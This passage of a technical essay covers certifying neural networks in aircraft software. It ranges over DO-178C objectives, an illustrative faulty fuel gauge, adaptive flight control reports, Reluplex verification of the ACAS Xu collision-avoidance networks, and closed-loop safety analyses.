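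Each line of code can be traced to the formula, and the formula to the gauge requirement, but no such link explains why a particular weight is 200 and not 20. For this reason, Cofer, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, called the traceability objectives irrelevant to machine learning in the 2023 talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Cofer argued that neither the weights nor the lines of code represent design choices that anyone can trace to a requirement. Wilkinson and colleagues, writing earlier, thought that inspection often could not establish traceability for a network, and that developers would have to show it through the network's behaviour.

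Structural coverage is even easier to achieve. The loop is the only branch in the code, and a single run makes its condition true eight times and then false once, so one test gives full statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC. The library routine for tanh may contain its own branches, but engineers can verify it once for all networks. With ReLUs, a shared line of code that chooses between x and 0 is also fully covered as soon as one neuron is active and another is not. Cofer complained that 100% coverage is too easy to reach for a network and does not detect unintended behaviour or missing data.

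Suppose six of the eight neurons give the correct reading by themselves, and the other two compute tanh(200s − 104) and tanh(200s − 116), where s is the sensor reading. The output adds 15 times the first of these two and subtracts 15 times the second. At s = 0.5 both are close to −1, and at s = 0.6 both are close to 1, so their contributions cancel to within about 0.01 of a percentage point. At s = 0.55 the first is close to 1 and the second is close to −1, so together they add 30 points, and the gauge shows 85% when the tank is 55% full.

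Tests at every tenth of the range would all pass, with perfect coverage. Setting the two output weights to 0 would remove the error without changing the code, the trace links or the coverage figures. Someone could at least find the midnight line in the earlier example. According to the abstract of the talk *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, unintended behaviour in conventional software has an identifiable place in the code or model, whereas in a learned system it may emerge from the training data.

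DO-178C does have objectives for parameter data, meaning files of values that the program reads, and a network's table of weights could count as such a file. Developers must show that the file is correct and complete and that the software meets its high-level requirements when using it. A checker can compare each entry in a table of runway lengths with a survey, but a weight has no independently correct value, so developers again have to check whether the whole network behaves properly.

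### What carries over unchanged

Much of the standard still applies to the program that runs a trained network. Engineers can treat the trained network as the specification and check that the aircraft's computer reproduces its outputs within a stated tolerance. They can also control versions of the weights, check memory use and measure the longest running time. The running time is easier to measure than for much conventional software, because the gauge does the same 16 multiplications and eight tanh evaluations for every reading.

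Checking the implementation matters because small numerical differences can have visible effects. In the faulty gauge, the output near s = 0.52 changes by up to 3,000 percentage points per unit of s, so rounding the reading by 0.001 can move the display by 3 points, which alone exceeds the permitted error. Even a correct implementation, however, does not fix a bad network. Cofer's diagram of the development process labels the work before and after training as mostly unchanged and places the gap at training.

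### The fuel gauge that Goodrich studied

Wilkinson and colleagues describe a real counterpart to this example, a neural network that the aerospace supplier Goodrich and Barron Associates worked on for measuring fuel in flight. Fuel tanks have awkward shapes and their sensors respond non-linearly, so engineers normally run a detailed model of the fuel system and store its results in a large lookup table. The two companies trained a network on the output of the same kind of model. The network needed far fewer computing resources than the table and could use the relations between sensors, which the table treated as independent.

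They stopped the learning before operation and tested the network on separate verification data. They then used mathematical analysis to show that the network's non-linearities between the test points were bounded and would not produce spurious readings. Such an analysis should rule out a sharp peak like the one in the invented gauge. This work came well before the deep-learning boom. The FAA report's bibliography lists papers by Zakrzewski from 2001 and 2002 on measuring fuel volume with networks and verifying their accuracy.

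The report used this example to derive conditions for any network that stays fixed in operation. The training data must represent the intended behaviour completely and correctly, and independent data must confirm the result. The safety argument about non-linear behaviour must cover the whole range of operating inputs, not only the tested points. Developers must also disable the learning mechanism so that it cannot restart in flight, and address any hazards that a conventional gauge would have.

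According to the report, the remaining concerns about the fixed gauge were much the same as for a conventional one. That conclusion seems reasonable for a system with a few numerical inputs and a trusted model that can give the right answer for any of them. It would be hard to justify for a network that detects runways in camera images, because no comparable model exists.

### Adaptive control as the first certification problem

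Most of the early work on certifying learned software concerned networks that keep learning after deployment. Jacklin (2008), of NASA's Ames Research Center, surveyed the problem in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*. Airliners already used a limited form of adaptation called gain scheduling, in which the computer selects among controller settings that engineers have calculated and tested for particular speeds and altitudes. But the FAA had certified no controller for civil airspace that learned new settings in flight, although neural networks had flown on research aircraft such as NASA's F-15.

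Jacklin grouped DO-178B's guidance into 25 topics and marked six as harder for adaptive software: performance requirements, general software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the overall certification plan and the life-cycle data. The last two were difficult partly because of the other four. He did not count traceability documents as a problem, but Wilkinson and colleagues later did. They probably disagree less than it seems, because producing a trace document is much easier than showing that it captures the complete behaviour of a system that learns.

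He considered requirements the critical gap. Engineers could specify a conventional controller using established measures of how far it is from instability, but they had no equally clear measures for a controller that changes itself. A controller that keeps learning also has a problem that a fixed network does not. When it performs well, its errors shrink to almost nothing, leaving the learning algorithm little but sensor noise to learn from. Adding a deliberate disturbance helps it learn but makes steady flight worse.

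In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, written for NASA in March 2015, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues surveyed intelligent and adaptive algorithms for civil aviation, sorted them by approach, and identified the certification gaps for each. Two of the five worked at the avionics maker Rockwell Collins and three at Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT). They expected adaptive control to make aircraft safer in adverse conditions, and software on unmanned aircraft to make high-level decisions normally left to pilots. But they saw serious barriers to deploying either under rules that require complete verification before operation.

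That June, in a conference paper also called *Certification considerations for adaptive systems*, the same five people proposed mitigation strategies for unmanned aircraft that might make certification possible. The NASA report is useful evidence of industry's interest because it has a date and involves an avionics company. However, it documents a contract to study certification, not a company asking researchers for a tool to verify a particular network.

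### The FAA report of 2016

In the first phase of the FAA study, NASA's Langley Research Center reviewed adaptive technology, including the fixed fuel gauge. In the second, Honeywell went through the DO-178B and DO-178C objectives for one example, a flight controller that learns continuously on board but uses its new settings only after a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a detected failure. Honeywell excluded networks trained beforehand and then frozen, so its detailed findings concern adaptive control and may not apply to deep networks in general.

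The controller was hard to test mainly because its settings depended on what had happened in flight and could take infinitely many values, so testers could not try them all. They often could not even say what output a test should produce, because they did not know what state the controller had reached through learning. The controller was still deterministic in the strict sense that the same inputs and the same learned state would always produce the same output.

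The table below separates the difficulties Honeywell found from those a fixed network already has. The middle column draws on the fuel-gauge example and Cofer's later criticisms.

| Activity under DO-178C | Fixed network | Further difficulty with the adaptive controller |
|---|---|---|
| Writing requirements | The training data carry part of the specification | Behaviour depends on flight history |
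| Tracing requirements | Links reach the code but do not explain the weights | Links must account for behaviour that keeps changing |
| Predicting test results | Possible where a trusted model gives the answer | Testers may not know the learned state |
| Measuring coverage | Very few tests give 100% | Coverage leaves out the range of learned states |
| Checking time and memory | Much as for conventional code | The worst case is harder to find |

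Honeywell found that some objectives, such as producing the executable code, were no harder than usual. It thought the same might be true of keeping software partitions separate and explaining discrepancies in test results. Honeywell lacked the resources to finish the analysis, so if a difficulty is missing from its table, that is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommended that developers first build a safety case, then derive requirements for the whole system from it, and only then apply DO-178C. For the example controller, this meant keeping each learned value within a range that engineers had verified, monitoring it in flight, and falling back to safe behaviour if it left that range. The controller should also ignore signals too weak to learn from, so that it would not adapt to noise, and blend smoothly between conventional and adaptive control. They wanted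 to use mathematical models and formal methods for much of the verification, because they thought testing alone could not cover the learned states.

They concluded that the existing regulatory framework needed no major change, which sounds optimistic given their own list of research needs. They had no technique for dividing the learned states into a manageable number of groups that behave alike, or for measuring how completely verification had covered those states. Some of the analysis tools they needed did not yet exist.

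The FAA published the study in April 2016, when excitement about image recognition was high, but much of the work was older and came from a separate interest in aircraft that could adjust to damage or changing conditions. The study describes an update to another aviation standard as expected in 2014, and Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj (2013) had already analyzed the DO-178B and C objectives for NASA in *Final report, regulatory considerations for adaptive systems*.

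### Alternative means and formal proof

FAA guidance accepts compliance with DO-178 as one way of showing that software is airworthy and allows others, but the alternatives were undefined, so companies tended to treat the guidelines as requirements. Some developers argued, in effect, that existing methods could satisfy every item in DO-178B even for adaptive software. Jacklin, on the other side of the debate, agreed that they could write the necessary documents, but the standard had no measure for judging whether those documents were adequate. It left that judgment to the FAA and its designated engineers, who had little to guide them without an approved adaptive system for comparison.

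DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C, strengthens the reply. It lets developers use formal methods, including proofs, to meet some objectives that would otherwise require review or testing. For the fuel gauge, a proof could show that the reading stays within 2 points of the reference model at every sensor value in range. The proof would fail because of the peak at 0.55, even if code coverage were complete. Engineers would still have to show that what they proved about the trained network also holds for the aircraft's code, and that the reference model matches the real tank.

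For one input, dense testing would work nearly as well as a proof if engineers also knew how fast the error could change. The faulty gauge's error changes by at most 3,000 points per unit of s. With 1,500 evenly spaced tests, every reading would lie within 1/3,000 of a test, so its error could differ from that test's by at most 1 point. If every test showed an error below 1 point, the 2-point limit would be guaranteed. Ten sensors tested at the same spacing would require 1,500¹⁰ tests, or about 6 × 10³¹. This makes methods that prove properties of whole regions at once attractive, and Reluplex was an early attempt at one for ReLU networks.

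DO-333 does not supply the requirement to be proved, though. "Within 2 points of the reference model" is precise enough to prove, but "recognises every runway" is not until someone defines which images contain a runway. Engineers trained a network on images because nobody could write that definition down. This is more a gap in what engineers know how to specify than in the standard.

Another approach is to limit what an unproven network can do. Rushby recommended the Simplex architecture, in which an untrusted controller operates inside a safe envelope and a certified controller takes over when the aircraft reaches the envelope's edge. He thought engineers more or less knew how to certify this arrangement. It suits ordinary flight better than flight in a damaged aircraft, which adaptive control was supposed to save, because damage can invalidate the envelope. Removing the envelope after damage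 requires a switch. Rushby considered an automatic switch impossible to certify and doubted that pilots would ever use a manual one.

### New guidance for learned components

By 2020 the discussion had shifted towards machine learning in general. The *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020) from AVSI, a research cooperative of aerospace companies and agencies, covered certification challenges and safety considerations for machine learning. In its notice of the report, AVSI listed open questions, including how to determine that a training set is correct and complete, how much retraining a network needs after a change of sensor, and whether Simplex monitors could work for very complex applications. The members released the report to stimulate research, not as a certification standard, and planned a follow-on project.

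The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) went further towards a procedure. In February 2023 it issued proposed guidance for comment on the first two of its levels of machine-learning application. The guidance set out "learning assurance", which extends the developer's obligations to the data and the training process, but it did not replace DO-178C. Collins and EASA also studied how formal methods could support learning assurance. As an example, they checked properties including stability and robustness in a network that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment.

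SAE, a standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE were preparing an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, through a joint committee. When Cofer outlined the draft in May 2023, under the designation AS6983, it had four stages:

1. Engineers define the conditions in which the network will operate, collect data that represent them, and train the network.
2. They verify the trained network, looking for unintended behaviour.
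3. They implement it with conventional software methods.
4. They show that the implementation on the aircraft's hardware keeps the verified properties.

The second stage addresses what code coverage misses. Cofer divided it into generalisation, stability and robustness. Generalisation concerns new inputs that fall between the training examples, like the reading of 0.55. Stability concerns small disturbances around known inputs, including adversarial examples. Robustness concerns inputs near the boundary of the intended operating conditions, a narrower meaning than in the literature on image classifiers. The draft was more specific than DO-178C about what to look for, but proving any of the three properties for a large vision network remained difficult.

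NASA followed in 2024 with a list of relevant and necessary evidence for learned components in aircraft. The list focused on feedforward networks trained offline and then kept fixed, the case Honeywell had left out. The document was research advice with no regulatory force, and its suggestions for a certification process were only preliminary.

Cofer suggested starting with two kinds of application. The first is level D software, which already gets approval largely as a black box, through tests against its requirements and without a search for unintended functions. A network at this level would need only modest additions, such as a description of its operating conditions and its data. The second kind can go up to level A, but the network must have only a few numerical inputs with known limits, so that developers can argue from proof, mathematical analysis or very dense testing that it has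 no unintended behaviour. Networks that interpret camera images fit neither description if their failure would be serious, and in 2023 Cofer did not think they could yet meet the objectives.

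## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network and the first verification tools

One of the first realistic networks that researchers checked with a verification tool was an experimental part of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. The network had only a few numerical inputs, each with known limits. The developers already had a table of advice for millions of situations, so they could specify what the network should do far more precisely than anyone could for a network that processes camera images.

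ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, which engineers designed as a successor to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large commercial aircraft carry worldwide. Once a second, it takes in seven values:

- the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
- the direction of the intruder
- the intruder's heading
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
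- the previous advisory

ACAS Xu picks one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four are weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees a second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees a second.

### A table too large for the aircraft

The developers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action can lead to several next states with known probabilities. They used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible outcomes, to score every advisory in every state. The scores balance the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. The resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes.

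*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the developers thinned the table by a factor of 180. That left 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which take up 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Modern computers can hold that much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the developers wanted something that would run on older avionics. They thought anything under 120 megabytes would be small enough.

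In 2016 Julian and four colleagues proposed training a neural network to reproduce the table. The network in the 2018 paper had about 600,000 weights and biases, one for every thousand numbers in the table, and took up 2.4 megabytes. Its preferred advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of the states, or about 2.4 million of them. Decision trees, the best alternative the team considered, disagreed with the table in more than 6% of states even at 100 megabytes.

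Training on the average squared error preserved the advice poorly. If the best two advisories score 10.0 and 9.9, an error of 0.06 in each can reverse their order, even when the average error is very small. The team therefore penalised an error more heavily if it lowered the score of the best advisory or raised that of another. A network trained this way kept 90% to 94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72% to 74% for one trained on the ordinary error.

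The network was also 50 times slower than the table, which was a problem because the system may have to track 30 intruders and evaluate the network hundreds of times a second. The team replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Only one has to run for any given state, and the 45 networks ran about 3% faster than the table. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers. Katz and colleagues report 300 ReLUs per network, or 50 per layer, which works out at 13,305 weights and biases per network and about 599,000 in total. Julian and colleagues report 45 per layer, so the two papers may describe slightly different versions.

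The first set of small networks was less safe than the table. In simulations of 10 million encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ with the networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. The networks reproduced a sharp penalty in the table badly, so the team removed it from the training data and applied it afterwards with a formula. They also accounted for some adjustments the system makes to the scores in flight. These changes lowered the probability with the networks to 1.451 × 10⁻⁴. If all encounters count equally, that is about 21 fewer near collisions than with the table in 10 million encounters, so the two were about equally safe.

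The networks would have spared the developers from certifying new hardware, but they created a new software problem. Julian and colleagues noted that nobody had used a neural network in certified, safety-critical avionics before, and that even millions of simulations could not guarantee correct behaviour in every state. NASA successfully flew ACAS Xu on its Ikhana aircraft in 2014, two years before the first paper on the networks, so that test is not evidence that the networks work in the air. Katz and colleagues called the networks an early prototype and said the main development of ACAS Xu was based on the table.

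### What a verifier has to decide

When an intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, slightly to the left of straight ahead, and flying towards the aircraft, the developers want the network to advise a strong right turn. The distance, the two angles and the two speeds can each lie anywhere in an interval, so the possible inputs form a five-dimensional box containing infinitely many points. A verifier searches this box for a counterexample, a point where the network rates another advisory at least as highly as the strong right turn. If the verifier can show that none exists, it has proved the property.

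An SMT solver is a natural tool for this because it decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. The limits of the box are linear constraints, and so are the weighted sums inside the network. The ReLUs are the difficulty, because each one can be either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting 0. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the whole network is linear and easy to analyse. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations, so a network with 300 ReLUs could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

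No known method avoids this kind of growth in every case. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete, by showing that a network can encode a standard logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find true and false values that satisfy every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not C" becomes 1 − C, and a single ReLU can evaluate the clause:

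1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

The result is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true, and 0 otherwise. A final node adds the results, so for a formula with n clauses the sum is n only if every clause is true. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the sum can reach n would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the proof has to exclude those values. The condition printed in the paper doesn't exclude 0.5. Requiring max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) to equal ½ fixes this, because only x = 0 and x = 1 satisfy it. The NP-completeness result therefore stands, but it concerns the worst case, and solvers for other NP-complete problems often do well in practice.

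### Tools before Reluplex

Zakrzewski's 2001 work on verifying fuel-gauge networks relied on mathematical analysis of that one application. Pulina and Tacchella published a more general method in 2010. According to Katz and colleagues, it replaced a network's smooth activation functions with straight-line pieces and passed the result to an existing SMT solver. If the solver found a counterexample that did not hold for the original network, the method refined the pieces and tried again. It could handle only tiny networks.

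In 2016, Bastani and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in a region around an input, keeping the region small enough that no ReLU switches on or off within it. This leaves one linear problem, which standard software solves quickly, but the answer holds only for that region.

### How Reluplex works

Reluplex extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear problems. Simplex keeps a list of equations and a current value for every variable. When a value is outside its limits, the algorithm rearranges the equations if necessary (a step called pivoting), then changes another variable in the same equation to bring the value back. It stops when all values are within their limits or when an equation shows that this is impossible.

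Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input sum and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It treats each violation as another error to repair, rather than deciding at the start whether each neuron is on or off.

The two-neuron network that returns its input shows how this works. Call the sums going into the neurons p and q, and the values coming out a and b. The equations are p = x, q = −x and y = a − b, and the ReLUs require a = max(0, p) and b = max(0, q). Katz and colleagues ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. With fewer variables than they use, the search goes like this:

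| Step | x | p | a | q | b | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y by raising a | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a should be max(0, 0) = 0 |
| Raise p to match a, which also changes x and q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The answer is yes, for example at x = 0.5, and Reluplex finds it without considering any on-off cases.

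Now suppose we ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output of −0.5 or less. Since x is not negative, q = −x can't be positive, so b must be 0. Then y = a, which can't be negative, so the answer is no. Reluplex derives limits like these throughout the search, and they often show that a ReLU is always on or always off.

Sometimes repairs alone never settle the question. Suppose the input lies between −1 and 1, and we ask whether the output can exceed it by at least 0.1. Setting a to 0.1 while x is 0 seems to work, but repairing the first ReLU then raises x to 0.1, so a has to rise to 0.2, and so on. After five repairs of the same ReLU, the program splits the problem into two cases, one where p is at least zero and one where p is at most zero. These are the cases of the earlier proof by hand, and the output equals the input in both, so it can never be larger. Two ReLUs have four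 on-off combinations, but two cases are enough here because the state of the first neuron determines that of the second.

The same effect made the ACAS Xu networks manageable. After Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the derived limits often settled all the others. When an early split led to a contradiction, the program could also undo every later split at once instead of one by one.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit on each. All eight questions had solutions. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 found none, while Yices and MathSat found two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer problems, found three within a second each but ran out of time whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex found all eight, taking at most 93 seconds for each.

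### Ten properties of the networks

The team then checked ten properties that the developers wanted the networks to have. Some applied to nearly all of the 45 networks and others to only one.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 109.6 |
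| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Slower intruder straight ahead, flying the same way: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
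| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left again | 1 | False | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
| 10. Intruder far away after a strong left: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The times add up to about ten days. Property 8 was false because of a real fault in the network. Reluplex found an input for which the network disagreed with the table, confirming a discrepancy that the developers had seen in simulations. The developers planned to retrain the network.

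Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the team considered this acceptable. The networks have a strong tendency to repeat the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rate another turn above "clear of conflict" even when the intruder is far away. The property therefore did not quite describe what its writers wanted. This explanation is plausible, but a verifier cannot show whether the network or the requirement is at fault, and someone who decides that only after seeing the result may be too lenient with the network.

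The team also tested local robustness, which adversarial examples had called into question for image classifiers. They took one network, five arbitrary inputs and five distances from 0.01 to 0.1, and checked whether any change to each input up to each distance could alter the advisory. Reluplex proved that none could in 19 of the 25 tests, with the longest proof taking four hours. In the other six it found a change that did, each time in under 20 minutes. Three of the inputs were robust at every distance tested, and the other two were robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05. Julian and colleagues had scaled each input to a range of one for training. If the distances use the same scale, 0.025 corresponds to a change of roughly 1,500 feet in the distance between the aircraft.

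Proving robustness for all inputs at once requires two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and the team managed this only for small networks. Reluplex was also limited to fully connected ReLU networks. Its successor, Marabou, came out in 2019 and accepts more kinds of network.

### Searching around an image

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), by Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues at the University of Oxford, presented a method for checking image classifiers. The method assumes that a user can name a region around one image in which every picture should clearly have the same label, rather than specify the correct label for every image. It then checks whether the network's label stays the same throughout that region. The user also chooses the permitted changes, or "manipulations", which might represent scratches or a slightly different camera angle.

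Their tool, DLV, makes the search finite by moving through the region in steps. This suits digital images, whose pixels have only 256 levels each. Even so, if each of the 784 pixels in a small image of a digit can go up one level, down one level or stay the same, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10³⁷⁴.

DLV reduces the work by dividing the values into groups, called features, and assuming that the groups are independent. With 98 groups of eight pixels, for example, searching each group separately would require only 98 × 3⁸ images, or about 643,000. But the attacks on image classifiers showed that tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. If the independence assumption is wrong, the search can miss an error that requires changes in several groups.

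The tool also carries the search from one layer of the network to the next. For each layer, it computes a region that covers the previous layer's region, then looks for steps fine enough to represent the earlier changes. Huang and colleagues do this because deeper layers are thought to separate image categories more clearly. A changed value in a hidden layer may not correspond to any image in the original region, so the tool has to check whether an error found there is real.

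Huang and colleagues say their method is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists for the given region and manipulations. The guarantee requires steps small enough that the label cannot change undetected between them. They acknowledge that finding such steps exactly is impractical, and their tool uses an approximation to reduce computing time. Katz and colleagues object to this reliance on small steps and claim that Reluplex has the advantage of leaving no gaps between points. The objection is weaker for the pixels of a digital image, which take only discrete values, than for hidden layers or sensor readings such as distance and speed.

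Huang and colleagues worked with networks much larger than those of ACAS Xu. They noted that even a small classifier of handwritten digits has more than 60,000 parameters and 21,632 neurons in its first layer, compared with 300 neurons in a whole ACAS Xu network. They ran DLV on networks for digits, small colour pictures, German traffic signs and ImageNet photographs. In 2016 and 2017, developers could therefore get a fairly strong guarantee for a small network or a weaker one for a network that reads traffic signs.

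### Who wanted the tools

The clearest early demand for verification came from the designers of the ACAS Xu networks. Julian and Kochenderfer worked on both compressing the table and Reluplex, and the 2016 compression paper already mentioned significant concerns about certifying a neural network. They needed to satisfy a regulator about a specific component, and they had a reason why simulation would not be enough.

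In their acknowledgements, Katz and colleagues credit an Intel grant with part of the funding and thank Neal Suchy of the FAA, Lindsey Kuper of Intel and Tim King of Google for comments and support. A group at Intel Labs began sponsoring and working with the Stanford team in late 2016 or early 2017. The group saw that neural networks were spreading into self-driving cars and flight control and that verification tools were not keeping up. It wanted to try the solver on more networks from safety-critical systems, and in 2017 it publicly invited anyone with a suitable one to get in touch, so at least in this case researchers were looking for industrial problems as well as responding to them.

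The thanks to Suchy show that someone at the FAA knew about the project and took an interest, but not that the agency paid for Reluplex or was ready to accept its proofs in a certification. A British research-council grant on mobile autonomy supported the Oxford work, and Huang and colleagues gave self-driving cars as their main motivation. Neither paper mentions funding or a request from an aircraft or car manufacturer.

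### Correct advice and avoided collisions

Each of the ten properties concerns a single answer from the network. Property 3, for example, covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead, with the aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. They are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. Even if the aircraft begins a strong turn immediately, it will have moved sideways by only about 20 feet. The proof shows that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" in this situation. That fault is worth ruling out, but by then no advisory can prevent the collision.

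What matters is the whole encounter, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the next set of inputs. Engineers call this the closed loop. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks prevent near mid-air collisions in the closed loop. They counted a near mid-air collision when the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally without any vertical separation. Their assumptions favoured the networks:

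- The sensors are perfect.
- The aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once.
- Both aircraft keep a constant speed.
- The intruder flies in a straight line.

They began by rounding the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, with positions going to the nearest cell of a 500-foot grid. The networks then receive only a finite number of different inputs, so a computer can run them on each one. This rounding also divided all the possible near collisions into 1,267,200 groups. The program worked backwards from each group in one-second steps. At each step it calculated where the aircraft could have been and kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advisory that led to the near collision. If no positions remained, the group was unreachable. If the program traced the positions back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the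 system is not yet active, it had found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision.

It usually found one in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. In one case, a slow aircraft received a turn advisory as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but could not get out of the way in time. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the path of an intruder coming up behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path. In a third, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the near collision, as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran suspected that this jump caused the failure.

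These results don't contradict Katz and colleagues, whose proofs did not cover whole encounters. They also don't show that compression made the system less safe, since Bak and Tran did not run the same encounters with the table. The slow aircraft might have been hit even with the table, because the system did not respond beyond 60,760 feet. Bak and Tran suggested a longer range as a possible remedy.

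The second encounter is more worrying because the system caused a near collision that would not otherwise have happened. The usual measure of safety compares the number of near collisions with and without the system, which can hide such cases. A system that prevents a hundred near collisions and causes ten still looks like a large improvement.

Random simulation also found some of the failures. Bak and Tran saw an average of 17 near collisions per batch of 1.5 million encounters at constant altitude, but only 0.07 per batch, or about one in every 14 batches, when the vertical separation was changing. Simulation missed the more extreme cases. In 150 million simulated encounters at constant altitude, the aircraft that received the advisories never flew faster than 452.3 feet per second in a near collision, while the backward search found a case in which it flew at 881.6.

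Bak and Tran did prove safety under narrower conditions, but only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs. If the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, no encounter that meets their assumptions ends in a near collision. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. They also proved safety for one fixed pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. With the original networks, they found a near collision when the aircraft flew at between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

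### Rounding errors and larger networks

Proofs like those from Reluplex also assume that a network's weights and sums are exact real numbers, but computers round them. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format has too few digits to store the extra 1. A network's rounding errors are usually much smaller, but they can matter when two advisories have almost the same score.

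Reluplex also rounds numbers. Exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers, checked the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots, and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded one in a million. They acknowledged that this increased confidence in the results without guaranteeing them. As one future remedy, they proposed having the solver produce a proof that a separate program could check. A certification authority would have good reason to ask for such a proof, since a mistake in the solver could otherwise make an unsafe network appear to be proven safe.

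Bak and Tran noted that rounding can still make some verification methods unreliable. They also cited the 2021 results of VNN-COMP, an international competition for neural-network verifiers, as evidence that these methods can be hard to scale to large and complex networks. Their own approach avoids this problem because it only runs the network on each rounded input, without analysing the layers. They thought this might appeal to certification authorities, since a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table.

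The amount of computation depends instead on the number of inputs, as it does for dense testing of a fuel gauge with several sensors. Five inputs are manageable because the backward search covers only the combinations that could lead to a collision, but a camera image has thousands of inputs or more. Calculating which images could have come a second earlier would also be much harder, because it requires a model of how the scene looks from every position.

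## Boeing: from adaptive flight control to steering on the ground

Boeing was involved in neural-network verification well before the deep-learning boom. According to NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), its Phantom Works division joined Georgia Tech and a research institute in West Virginia as partners in a project to fly neural networks on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. One of the project's three objectives was to develop ways to verify neural networks for flight-critical use.

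Conventional flight-control software relies on a model of the intact aircraft. If part of the tail jams, the model is wrong and the pilot's commands no longer have their usual effect. The project aimed to build networks that would learn the aircraft's new behaviour in flight, fast enough for the pilot to land.

### Twenty-three weights that kept learning

The first network to fly was fixed after the team trained it on wind-tunnel data. During 15 flights in spring 1999, it estimated how the aircraft would respond to its controls, and a separate control algorithm used the estimates. This worked over a limited range of speeds at two altitudes, but the network could not have helped after damage because it could not learn in flight.

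A later version did not use the estimates. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections to the control commands whenever the aircraft did not respond as it should. NASA planned to fly this version in early 2004, but the flight evaluation took place in early 2006.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe how it learned. Each network multiplied its inputs by weights and added up the results, with no hidden layers. The three networks had 23 weights between them. Leaving out a damping term, the program changed each weight 80 times a second by

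−G × error × input × 0.0125

where G sets the speed of learning. If G is 1, the error is 0.5 and the input is 2, the weight falls by 0.0125 at each step, or by 1 every second.

As precautions, the engineers limited the size of each weight and made the networks ignore errors inside a "dead zone", so that the networks would not keep adapting to trivial errors. They set the dead zone at 120% of the errors that occurred when they simulated fairly aggressive manoeuvres in an undamaged aircraft.

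### Flying with a jammed tail surface

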